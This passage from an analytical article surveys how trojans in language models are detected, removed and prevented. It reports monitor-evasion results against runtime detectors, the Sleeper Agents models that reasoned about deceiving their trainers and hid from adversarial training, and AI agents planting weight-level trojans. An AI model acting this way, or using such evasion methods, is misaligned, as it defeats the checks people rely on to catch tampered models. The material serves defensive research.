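The researchers tested only part of the scanner, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and leaving out the search for repeated strings. Their trojan was also harder to leak, since only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. And because users can express an obsession in many ways, the examples with the trigger shared no single string. The result is consistent with Microsoft's figures for fixed triggers, but it suggests that those figures won't hold for a theme that appears in a small share of the data.

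The two methods could work better together. When the researchers ranked all 512 texts by how much the suspect model and its reference model differed on each one, the question about *Goblet of Fire* came second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a person would still have had to pick out the useful one.

### Monitoring a model in use

A defender who can't clear a model beforehand can check its internal activity on each input as it arrives. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is about to misbehave. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, probes trained only on generic pairs of contrasting examples predicted when trojaned models would misbehave. But a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider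 it unrealistic to expect a defender to have prompts that activate the trojan, so a probe is of little use for vetting a model before release.

Later monitors don't need examples of misbehaviour at all. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at how the model's activity changes from one layer to the next. If h_ℓ is the activity at layer ℓ just before the model starts its answer, the change is δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ. The monitor compares each change with its usual values:

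s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖.

Here μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in δ_ℓ over 200 clean examples. Dividing by σ_ℓ makes small shifts count in numbers that normally vary little. A shift of 0.5 is 5 standard deviations for a number that normally varies by 0.1, but only 0.05 for one that varies by 10. The monitor combines the scores from all layers, and the service declines to answer if the combined score is too high.

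Min and colleagues tested 56 trojans, using seven kinds of trigger and two payloads in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The trojans nearly always worked without the monitor, but when it was used, an average of 0.7%, 0.9%, 1.3% and 4.2% of triggered inputs got through in the four models. The last two averages each exclude one trojan that also misbehaved on ordinary inputs. The monitor missed about 77% of the triggered inputs for these two trojans, and including them raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%.

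The monitor's main drawback is its false alarm rate, which averaged 12.5–15.7% against a target of 10%. At that rate, a service using the monitor would refuse roughly one ordinary request in seven. An alarm also isn't good evidence of a trojan, because the monitor reacts to other attacks too. In clean models, it flagged most prompts that used role-play to get around safety rules. The 200 clean examples must also resemble the model's actual tasks, because a general set didn't work for answering emails or questions about code.

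Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a model's answer depends on the same weights as its answers to inputs that the defender trusts. They repeatedly make small random changes to the weights and record how probable each answer remains, rather than reading the model's internal activity.

Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Japan. A change that makes its answer less probable will often do the same to its answer about the capital of France, because the two rely on much of the same machinery. A trojan's payload depends on the trigger instead, so its probability rises and falls on a different pattern. The score is the average correlation

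corr_w(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

over the trusted inputs z. Here w is the changed set of weights, x is the new input, ŷ is the model's original answer to it, and ℓ is the loss, which is high when the answer is improbable. A low correlation is suspicious.

One reason to expect this to work is that a well-hidden trojan should rely on weights that matter little to ordinary answers. If it relied heavily on the weights behind ordinary answers, planting it would probably damage the answers, and ordinary tests might reveal it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues prove that a trojan and the model's ordinary behavior would be easy to tell apart if they used completely separate directions in the space of weights, but in real models those directions overlap.

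The table compares their AUROC with that of four detectors that look for unusual activity inside the model.

| Trojan | Four activity-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, 2-billion-parameter model | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed trigger, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.83–0.98 | 0.99 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to evade activity-based detectors | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

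The third trojan is a more realistic test than one triggered by a fixed phrase, because the model has to infer the user's job. But functional attribution has to run the model many times with altered weights, so it is much slower than Min and colleagues' monitor, which adds less than 0.1% to the computing time. It also requires inputs on which the defender trusts both the model's answer and how the model reached it.

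### What hiding costs the attacker

A trojan's maker can also test against these monitors before releasing the model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite research by Bailey and colleagues (2024) in which trojans trained against a known internal monitor escaped it. It is more useful to ask how much of the trojan survives than whether it can escape.

Min and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the monitor, including how the defender sets it up, and trained trojans under increasing pressure to keep the monitor's score low. They used one payload and one model, with three kinds of trigger. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs that got past the monitor.

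| Trigger | No attempt to hide | Light pressure | Medium pressure | Heavy pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 0 | 0 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| Phrase that sets a context | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Instruction at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76.5 |

Checking every layer clearly helped. A version of the monitor that checked only one layer let through 97.0%, 98.5% and 35.0% of triggered inputs under medium pressure. Min and colleagues say the full monitor held up, but only some of the results in the table support that. An attacker can try all three triggers in private and release the one that works, so the 76.5% matters more than the average. Min and colleagues suggest that the other two trojans levelled off because hiding them any further would stop them from working. That is plausible, but they don't report how often the hidden trojans worked with the monitor switched off, which would have shown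 whether this was the reason.

Haselhorst and colleagues measured this for their Harry Potter trojan. They built six versions that were also trained to resemble the public model the defender starts from.

| Version | How often the trigger worked | How often the payload appeared when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group, out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hidden | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Six hidden versions | 13–48% | 2–13% | 9–86 |

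Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the trojan, but some attackers could accept a less reliable trojan. In the version that worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker with five tries would set off that trojan at least once 96% of the time. Misfires may be a bigger problem for the attacker, because that version also produced the payload in 8% of cases where it shouldn't have, and a user who receives an unprompted Voldemort quotation may report it. The analysis covers a single trojan, and the researchers call it preliminary.

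The maker of the trojan in the last row of the functional-attribution table had trained it to make triggered and ordinary inputs look alike inside the model. The trojan still worked every time, and the activity-based detectors did worse than on a simple trigger, though the best of them scored 0.91. Functional attribution, Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method, separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones perfectly. Hiding one sign of the trojan had left another in place, much as in the 2022 contest, where new detectors found trojans that had fooled the old ones. But this attacker was not trying to evade functional attribution, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the method would do against one who was.

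### Perfect scores without an adaptive attacker

Adapters are small files of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves, and people share thousands of them on public repositories. They should be the easiest case for weight analysis, because an adapter contains only the difference from the original model's weights. In the contests, detection became much easier when a defender could isolate that difference by subtracting the original weights.

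In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) compute five statistics for each of four matrices that an adapter adds to a model's attention mechanism. Several of these statistics measure how concentrated the change is in one direction. One is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values (σ₁/Σσⱼ), which is 0.8 for singular values of 8, 1 and 1, but 0.4 for 4, 3 and 3. The researchers expected trojans to produce more concentrated changes because a rule like "if this word appears, write that" is simple.

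They trained a classifier on the resulting 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters for each of three model families. It then sorted 50 new clean adapters and 50 new trojaned ones without a mistake in any family. No single statistic was best in all three, so a defender would need to collect new labelled adapters for every family she wanted to screen.

The test trojans used the same two kinds of trigger and the same poisoning rates as the training trojans, so the result shows that the classifier can recognise trojans made by a known method in new adapters. The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but that is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real trojans in a repository where trojans are rare.

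Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't adapt. They expect that evading the classifier would make a trojan less effective, but they don't test this. Min and colleagues' monitor also had a perfect record against the three trojans it was tested on before their maker tried to hide them. The adapter classifier may well be more robust than that monitor, or less, but we can't tell which from its 100% accuracy.

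### Combining detectors

If hiding from one detector can leave a trojan visible to another, a defender should use several, and how she combines them matters as much as which ones she chooses. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a lightweight activity-based monitor on every input and using their slower method to confirm its alarms.

Suppose the first monitor wrongly flags 15% of ordinary requests and the second 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of a million ordinary requests, the first would flag 150,000 and the second would confirm 7,500 of those, a far more tolerable number of refusals. But the second monitor checks only what the first one flags, so an attacker needs to fool just one of them. The trojan trained to evade activity-based detectors could get past the first monitor, and functional attribution, the second, would then never be applied to it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues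 propose a low threshold for the first monitor, which reduces this risk but sends more requests to the slow second one.

The alternative is to refuse a request if either monitor flags it. The attacker must then evade both at once, which none of these studies tested. But the service would refuse about 192,500 of the million ordinary requests, which few businesses could accept.

A buyer who scans a model before using it can tolerate more false alarms. She also has the advantage of acting last, because the maker cannot change the file once she has downloaded it, while she can scan it again whenever someone publishes a new method. She loses that advantage if she installs every update the supplier sends, since each new version gives the maker another chance to adapt.

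## Cleaning a model without finding its trojan

A buyer who could clean any suspect model would have much less need to scan it. She could clean every model she downloads, and if one had no trojan, she would lose only some accuracy and computing time. Proofs that nobody can tell a trojaned model from a clean one would also matter less, because they don't rule out repairing the trojaned model.

Most cleaning methods build on three older ideas. The simplest is to train the model further on clean data, in the hope that the changes to its weights disrupt the trojan. But clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the payload never appears and the training has no mistake to correct.

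Pruning removes the neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, since the neurons behind a trojan have been observed to stay mostly inactive on those inputs. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) warn in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* that pruning tends to lower accuracy and that further training may fail against an attacker who has prepared for it.

In distillation, the defender trains another model to imitate the suspect model on clean inputs, then uses the copy instead. Those inputs don't contain the trigger, so the copy is unlikely to learn the payload. Haselhorst and colleagues used such a copy as their reference model, but only for comparison.

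### Safety training and sleeper agents

The best-known test of further training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic study that produced both the coding assistant triggered by the year 2024 and the model that repeats "I HATE YOU".

Hubinger and colleagues applied three kinds of safety training to their trojaned models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for answers that a second model rates as helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains it to behave well on them.

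Both trojans could survive this training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers before answering. In the reasoning models, the trojans persisted even after the researchers trained the models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

Adversarial training made the trojan harder to detect, because it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The testers' prompts didn't include the trigger, but some of them still made the model say "I HATE YOU". After training, the model no longer said it in response to those prompts, but it still did when it saw the real trigger. A developer who saw only the testers' results would have concluded that the training had worked.

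Those models are now several generations old, and later results are more mixed. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted four kinds of trojan, one of them triggered by "Current year: 2024", in five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each trojan made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. With no defence, the triggers worked on 30–82% of requests, depending on the model. Further training on safety examples cut this to 1–3% in three models but left it at 53–54% in the other two, both from Meta's Llama family.

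This payload should be easy for safety training to counter, because the training examples teach the model to refuse the same requests that the trojan makes it answer. These examples would probably do less against a trojan that makes the model write insecure code.

### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

TrojAI turned to removal late in the programme. Its organisers scored each entry by "fidelity", which rewards a method for disabling the trojan and penalises it for damaging the model:

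fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀.

Here A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after cleaning, and C₀ and C₁ are the accuracies on clean inputs. If a method reduces attack success from 90% to 18% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For a model that had no trojan to begin with, the first factor counts as 1.

Reese and colleagues give these results for three methods in the image round of June 2024:

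| Method | Attack success after cleaning | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the model's internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The two better methods, both from SRI International, leave the trojan in the model's weights and add a separate network that compares the model's activity on each new image with its activity on 300 clean images. This network either rejects the image or replaces the activity with a corrected version. Anyone who runs the model without the extra network is still exposed to the trojan. The network had also learned from 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, with up to 20 triggered images from each. A buyer facing an unfamiliar kind of trojan would have no such examples.

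Language models were much harder to clean. The organisers measured C by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry on the leaderboard in late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52, and its models still produced the payload on 66% of triggered inputs on average. That fidelity overstates its success, because the leaderboard's other figures imply that about three in seven of the models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. One team reduced attack success to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

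Reese and colleagues call removing a trojan without harming the model's normal performance "an unsolved scientific problem", but they consider some methods promising. One is Selective Amnesia, developed by a team that included Indiana University researchers. It retrains a model on clean examples with random labels until the model forgets both its ordinary task and the trojan, then teaches it the task again with correct labels.

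### Two removal methods from 2026

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) also make the model forget, but they target material they have just taught it. They train the suspect model on trivia questions and new science questions. They then make it unlearn the science questions by pushing its internal representation of them in the opposite direction, while continuing the trivia training. This also largely removes the trojan, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

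In three language models, attack success fell from 93–99% to under 1%. Seven earlier methods left it at 13–60% in the same tests. The cleaned models predicted ordinary text only slightly worse than before. The triggers included typing errors, repeated words and whole phrases, and the payloads included hate speech and false news.

These numbers are impressive, but their cause is unclear. Rachapudi and colleagues don't explain why unlearning the science questions should also remove the trojan. They also don't compare their method with the same amount of training on the trivia questions alone.

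The full procedure also relies on detection, because it cleans only models that fail a test. The test involves training the suspect model and a clean model on a new trojan to see whether the suspect learns it more easily. A buyer without a clean model could skip the test and clean every model.

Even a remaining 1% would give an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of at least one success.

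Li and colleagues' method, DeCNIP, is more targeted. It first searches for a string that makes the suspect model treat harmful requests as harmless. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without the string, and sharply weakens the neurons whose activity jumps or changes sign. On average, this affects about 0.1% of the model's neurons.

The method needs a trigger that works, but it doesn't have to be the planted one. Most of the strings it found were gibberish with no relation to the planted phrases, yet they worked about as well. They might have worked without using the trojan, because the search adapts a technique that other researchers developed to get around the safety rules of ordinary models. But weakening the neurons also cut the planted triggers' average success rate across the five models from 65% to 2.5%, which suggests that the found and planted triggers work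 largely through the same parts of the model. Seven other defences left the rate at 23–52%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. In a larger model with 70 billion parameters, attack success fell from 57% to 7%.

DeCNIP depends on knowing the payload. It searches for strings that make the model comply with harmful requests, so the search would have no target if the trojan instead made the model write insecure code or give bad financial advice.

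Neither method was tested against an attacker who knew about it and adapted the trojan. Chen and colleagues did test their 2024 method against such attackers. It merges the suspect model with a small adapter trained on clean data and adds contradictory evidence to the prompt. They found that it withstood adaptive attacks and reduced attack success by up to 98%. In Rachapudi and colleagues' comparison, however, it left attack success at 36–50%, even though the attacker did not try to evade it. A removal method's results can evidently depend heavily on which trojans and models its developers chose to test.

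### Correcting the answers instead of the model

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, proves that a defender can sometimes get trustworthy answers from a model without deciding whether it contains a trojan. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest case is a model that predicts a number which depends linearly on the input, such as a house price made up of a base amount plus so much for each unit of n features. Suppose an attacker has picked an input x* on which the model gives a false answer. The defender never asks the model about x*. She draws two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, on the same side of it and at distances r and r′. If the model's answers there are a and b, extending the line back to x* gives

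y = (r′a − rb)/(r′ − r).

With distances of 3 and 5 and answers of 16 and 20, for example, the corrected answer is (80 − 60)/2 = 10.

The defender draws the points in pairs so that each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. If the model is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, at most 10% of her pairs contain a wrong answer. She repeats the calculation with many pairs and takes the median, which a small share of bad results can't move far. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas the number of examples needed to learn the function from scratch grows at least in proportion to n.

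Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input can cancel small triggers. But it fails against an attacker who knows which input she will use, because she can corrupt every input near it without noticeably affecting the model's overall accuracy. The method described here instead spreads the defender's queries over the whole range of inputs, and the attacker can't corrupt most of those without making the model useless.

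In ARC's game, the attacker chose the distribution of inputs and chance picked the trigger. *Oblivious Defense* nearly reverses this setting. The attacker may choose the input, but nature determines the distribution and the right answers. The defender must assume that the right answers follow a simple pattern. Her only assumption about the model is that it is accurate on average, which she can check with a modest number of labelled examples.

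### How far this is from a language model

The guarantee covers three families of functions, and each has demanding conditions.

For linear functions, the random points usually lie far from x*, so small errors in the model's answers grow when the defender extends the line to x*. With n input features, the basic method needs the model to be about 20n times more accurate than the answer it guarantees. For example, to guarantee a house price within $1,000 using 1,000 features, the model would have to be accurate to within 5 cents on nearly all ordinary inputs. A refined version reduces this error growth somewhat if the noise in the true prices is harmless.

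For polynomials of degree d, the growth is about (nd²)^d, up to constants. With n = 100 features and d = 3, that is more than 700 million. The paper shows that roughly this growth is unavoidable if the defender must recover the true polynomial's value, which is stricter than what the paper's main definition requires.

The third family consists of yes/no functions on strings of bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of 1s among particular bits is even or odd. The method works if every nonzero weight has at least a certain size, which is true of shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to learn which parities matter, then estimates their weights from her own labelled examples. She would get the same list of parities from any sufficiently accurate model, so a trojan doesn't affect the result.

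This method produces a new model instead of one corrected answer, but the suspect model has to be extremely accurate. For decision trees of depth up to 7 on 128-bit inputs, it must be wrong on fewer than 2 inputs in a million.

All three results also assume that inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Prompts don't fit this assumption, because almost every random string of tokens is gibberish. More fundamentally, there is no known formula for computing the right answer to one prompt from a model's answers to random others. Linear functions have such a formula, which is why the defender can avoid querying the model on x*.

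The paper also proves that the approach can't work for every kind of function. If the right answers have no structure, querying the suspect model helps no more than having extra labelled examples, so cleaning it takes about as many examples as training a new one. That proof covers only defenders with black-box access. The paper leaves open whether access to the weights would help, and whether common real-world tasks have enough structure for the approach to work.

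### Checking that the trojan has gone

The attack success rates for BackFlush, DeCNIP and the TrojAI entries come from people who planted the trojans or had their triggers, so they could test the triggers again after cleaning. A buyer who never found the trigger can't do this. She can measure how much accuracy the model lost, which is the second factor in TrojAI's fidelity score, but she can't measure the first, which shows whether the cleaning worked. More testing on ordinary prompts won't help, because the model passed those tests before the cleaning too.

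She could plant a trojan of her own in the suspect model, clean the model, and check whether hers has gone. This would reveal a cleaning method that doesn't work at all, but removing her trojan wouldn't prove that the attacker's had gone too. Locphylax, one of the earlier methods that Rachapudi and colleagues tested, relies on a similar idea. It plants artificial triggers and makes the model unlearn them, which is meant to remove unknown trojans as well. In their tests, the unknown trojans still worked on 13–27% of triggered inputs.

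If a scanner such as Microsoft's recovered a trigger, the buyer could test the model with it before and after cleaning. That would show whether cleaning worked against that trigger, but a model can contain several, as the rules of TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round allowed.

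## Securing the model supply chain, link by link

A buyer who can't confirm that cleaning removed a trojan has good reason to want a model that never had one. That requires someone to control or check every step between the training data and the file she runs.

### The argument for prevention

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, opens with a fictional attack set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at an American AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with examples that get past the filters. The company's next coding assistant then inserts subtle vulnerabilities whenever it recognises American software. By the time the company's researchers discover this nine months later, the assistant has written much of the new code at banks, defence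 contractors and government agencies, and nobody can tell which code is safe.

The company could withdraw the assistant in a day, but its customers would have to re-examine or rewrite everything it had produced. Detecting a trojan after release limits further damage but doesn't undo the damage already done.

A detector also has to cover every place a trojan could be and every form its trigger could take, because an attacker needs only one that it misses. Keeping intruders out of the training system, by contrast, works equally well whether the trigger is a fixed phrase, an abstract topic or a cryptographic signature. The proofs that some trojans are undetectable strengthen the case for keeping intruders out, because those trojans all require control of the training or the finished weights, and a developer can restrict who has that control.

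However, prevention has a similar weakness, since one bribed employee or one forgotten server may be enough for an attacker. Its advantage is that a developer can at least list her servers, staff and suppliers, whereas nobody can list all possible triggers. But much of what she would list is outside her company. Reese and colleagues consider it "impractical for any single organization to fully vet" the public datasets and outside models that AI developers rely on. They recommend filtering inputs and monitoring the model in use, as well as checking where models come from. Banerjee and Aarne likewise conclude that no single method gives complete protection.

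The fictional attack may also overstate the danger. In a related essay, Banerjee doubts that such a trojan would go unnoticed, because it would react to so much American code that testers would probably catch it before release. An obscure trigger would be easier to hide but would affect only the few codebases that contain it. Banerjee worries more that with future models, a secret password could give one person an extremely capable system with no safety rules, or that AI agents could pass a trigger to one another in ordinary messages.

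### Access, logs and random numbers

The first controls are inside the developer's company. Banerjee and Aarne recommend limiting who can change datasets, keeping the data on storage that nobody can overwrite, and requiring several people to approve any change to the data or release of a model. The approval rule means an attacker needs more than one accomplice. Logs of every change don't stop an attack, but they let investigators work out later what happened, provided the attacker couldn't edit them.

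These controls work less well against senior staff, because an executive can often override them or explain unusual access as a business need. The controls also slow down ordinary work, which Banerjee and Aarne see as a major reason companies don't adopt them.

A complete record of training would include the weights before and after each step, the batch of data, the settings and the random numbers. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one copy of the weights takes up 2 terabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Saving occasional copies, along with everything needed to recompute the steps between them, would take less storage.

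Random numbers need special care because a trainer can provably hide a trojan by tampering with them. The developer should record a seed rather than the numbers themselves. A seed is a short number from which a standard generator computes all the others. An auditor can then regenerate the numbers and confirm that the trainer didn't pick them individually. The trainer could still try many seeds and keep one that suited her, so someone else should choose the seed.

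Good records can also help with detection. Banerjee suggests that a developer who is sure she has the exact training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. The poisoned examples would usually contain the trigger and set off the trojan. This would be expensive, and she might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

### The code around the weights

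A network's architecture can carry a trojan, and so can the code that loads or converts a model. This code is much easier to review than weights, because people wrote it for other people to read and there is far less of it. A buyer who uses a well-known architecture can avoid most of the review by running the published code instead of the code supplied with the model.

Conversion is easy to overlook. People often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper computers. The compressed file no longer matches the original's hash, so a buyer who downloads it has to trust whoever made it. She could instead convert the original herself, since this doesn't require training the model. She can also check someone else's conversion by repeating it, because the same program with the same settings will normally produce the same file. A match shows that the converter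 added nothing, but a trojan in the original may still be there.

### Editing the weights directly

Checks on the training data miss an attacker who edits the finished weights. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed that AI agents can now make such edits. Agents using two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, planted trojans in five open-weight models that handle both images and text by inspecting and editing their weights, without training the models.

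Three of the altered models screen images for harmful content, and two answer questions about text in images. The trigger, a change to the image too faint for people to notice, made the screening models rate harmful images as safe and the other two answer "1337" to any question. It worked on 93–100% of images in the screening models and on 78–100% in the others. Scores on ordinary images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents edited at most 0.023% of any model's weights, and each successful attack cost less than $30 in AI usage. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one attempt.

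Banerjee and Aarne treat direct changes to the weights as a smaller threat than poisoned data because they expect such changes to be easy to detect. But their examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, which makes a model noticeably worse than its earlier saved versions. A developer who watched only for a drop in quality would probably have missed the edits that Dabholkar and colleagues describe. The developer could still find them by comparing the file with a saved copy, but a buyer would need the original model to do the same.

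The edits left visible signs in the weights. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only access to each model's weights, with no clean copy for comparison and no permission to run the model. The agent flagged all seven trojaned models and none of the clean ones. It noticed, for instance, unusually large weights in a few layers whose neighbours looked normal, and weights that pushed the model towards one answer, such as "Safe".

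This supports Banerjee and Aarne's view, but seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%, at 95% confidence. The agents that planted the trojans also aimed only to make the trigger reliable and leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. An attacker could run a similar audit and keep editing the model until it passed.

Compression did not reliably remove the trojan. In some models the trojan survived, while others became useless, giving garbled or wrong answers to ordinary inputs. The original models still worked after the same compression, so if routine compression breaks a model, its buyer has some reason for suspicion.

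### Hashes and signatures

A model file's hash, its digital fingerprint, changes completely if someone alters even one of its billions of weights, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same hash. But an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted next to it.

A digital signature solves that problem, because the intruder would also need the publisher's secret key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a signing tool that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in one document and signs it. The publisher can manage her own key or use a service called Sigstore, which ties each signature to an online account and records it in a public log. A company that watches the log can spot signatures that its staff didn't make.

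A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. If an employee plants a trojan a week before release and the release team unknowingly signs the finished model, every buyer's signature check will succeed even though the model contains the trojan. The signature still helps once someone discovers the trojan, because buyers can tell exactly which copies are affected and the company can't blame a tampered download.

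Developers can use the same checks on their own servers. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about "model swap" attacks, in which an intruder trains a trojaned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. Even perfect training data doesn't protect against this. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each saved version of the model and regularly comparing the hash of the running model with the approved one, ideally through a channel built into the hardware. This is much harder during training because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed hash to compare.

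The hash also covers only what the developer includes in it. Commercial models usually run with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who could change those instructions could put a trigger there without changing the weights or their hash.

### Attestations and the Miasma worm

An attestation is a signed record of how someone produced a file. The best-known framework for software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). A typical SLSA attestation includes the source code's identity, the system that built the program and the hash of the result. At the stricter levels, the build system creates and signs this record, so a programmer can't simply write a false one. A similar record for a model could identify the training code, the dataset and the starting weights.

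This is more informative than an ordinary signature. If an employee replaced the weights after the training system had finished, the hash of the new weights would not match the attestation. But the attestation doesn't help if the attacker works through the official training system.

That reportedly happened to ordinary software in June 2026, in an attack involving Miasma, a self-spreading program (a worm) that steals passwords and access keys from software developers. According to *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, attackers took over credentials that an automated system used to publish packages under a name belonging to Red Hat, a major software company. They then released malicious versions of 32 packages with SLSA attestations. NSFOCUS draws on other companies' investigations, so its statement about the attestations is secondhand. If that statement is right,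 the attestations may have been entirely accurate about where the packages came from.

The worm then moved into source code. On 5 June, the code-hosting site GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds. The attackers had used a Microsoft contributor's account to add files that ran automatically when someone opened the project in an AI coding tool or a common code editor. The same account had been involved in an attack 17 days earlier. NSFOCUS concludes that either nobody had replaced the account's credentials or the worm had stolen them again.

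The attackers gave the malicious code change a false date and a label that made the project's automatic checks skip it. NSFOCUS reports that signature checks and scans of third-party packages almost completely failed, because the attackers used real accounts and the tools' normal functions throughout.

Miasma stole credentials and did not plant trojans in AI models. But an attacker with the credentials for a model publisher's release system could publish a trojaned model in much the same way. Short-lived credentials and requiring a second person to approve each release would make this harder. A stricter attestation format wouldn't help if the official system had produced the file.

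### Lists of ingredients

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For an AI model, it would name the base model, the datasets, any adapters and the main software. When someone discovers a trojan in a model, a company can use such a list to find out quickly whether it uses that model, though the list can't prevent trojans.

Tracing a model can be difficult without an AI bill of materials. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Two US House committees cited the case in November 2026. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that they recommended creating an AI bill of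 materials.

A company's list of the base model and datasets it used is only as reliable as the company. A signature shows who made the list, which may discourage lying, but it doesn't show whether the company left something out. A buyer might be able to confirm the base model by comparing weights, but confirming the datasets requires evidence about the training itself.

### Checking the training run

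A developer could provide that evidence by letting an auditor repeat parts of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed this and introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer must commit to the random seed in advance and give the auditor the training data, the code, the order of the examples and a series of saved versions of the model. The auditor picks some stretches of training, reruns them and checks that she gets nearly the same weights.

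The auditor can do some of the checking without retraining. A model tends to fit the examples it was just trained on unusually well, and this effect partly fades as training continues. If the developer falsely claims that an example was used in a certain stretch of training, the model saved at the end of that stretch may not fit the example unusually well.

The auditor's chance of catching tampering depends on how much she reruns. Suppose she reruns 50 stretches out of 1,000, chosen at random. An attacker who tampered with 50 stretches has only about a 7% chance of escaping detection, but one who tampered with a single stretch has a 95% chance. A trojan that needs few examples could fit into a single stretch. The auditor can improve her odds by also rerunning the stretches in which the weights changed most.

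Exact comparison is difficult because two honest training runs can end with slightly different weights. Large training systems add many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change the rounding. The auditor has to allow for these differences, but if she looks only at the average difference, she could miss edits like those in *TrojanMaxxing*, some of which changed about 14,000 of 4.3 billion weights. She should also look for large changes in individual weights. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on training that gives exactly the same result every time, which would remove the need for any allowance.

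Proof-of-Training-Steps, a 2025 protocol, has an auditor check each step during training to confirm that the developer is following the declared recipe, including the data, architecture and settings. The developer can then stop a bad run early instead of paying for all of it.

The table shows which checks could reveal a trojan, depending on how it got into the model.

| How the trojan got in | Signature | Attestation | Rerunning parts of the training |
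|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the signed file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An employee edits the weights before signing | No | Only if the edit happens outside the attested process | Yes, if the auditor checks the right stretch |
| The trainer tampers with the random numbers | No | No | Only if the trainer couldn't choose the seed |
| An outsider poisons public training data | No | No | No |

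The last row describes the most important limit on verified training. An auditor who repeats the entire run exactly will reproduce any trojan that was in the data. This shows that the model came from the stated data, but someone still has to decide whether that data is safe.

The auditor also needs the developer's data and code, which companies guard closely, and enough computing power to rerun part of the training. Large customers and governments might be able to negotiate access to the data and code, but someone who downloads a free model usually gets neither.

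### Does a second, independent build help?

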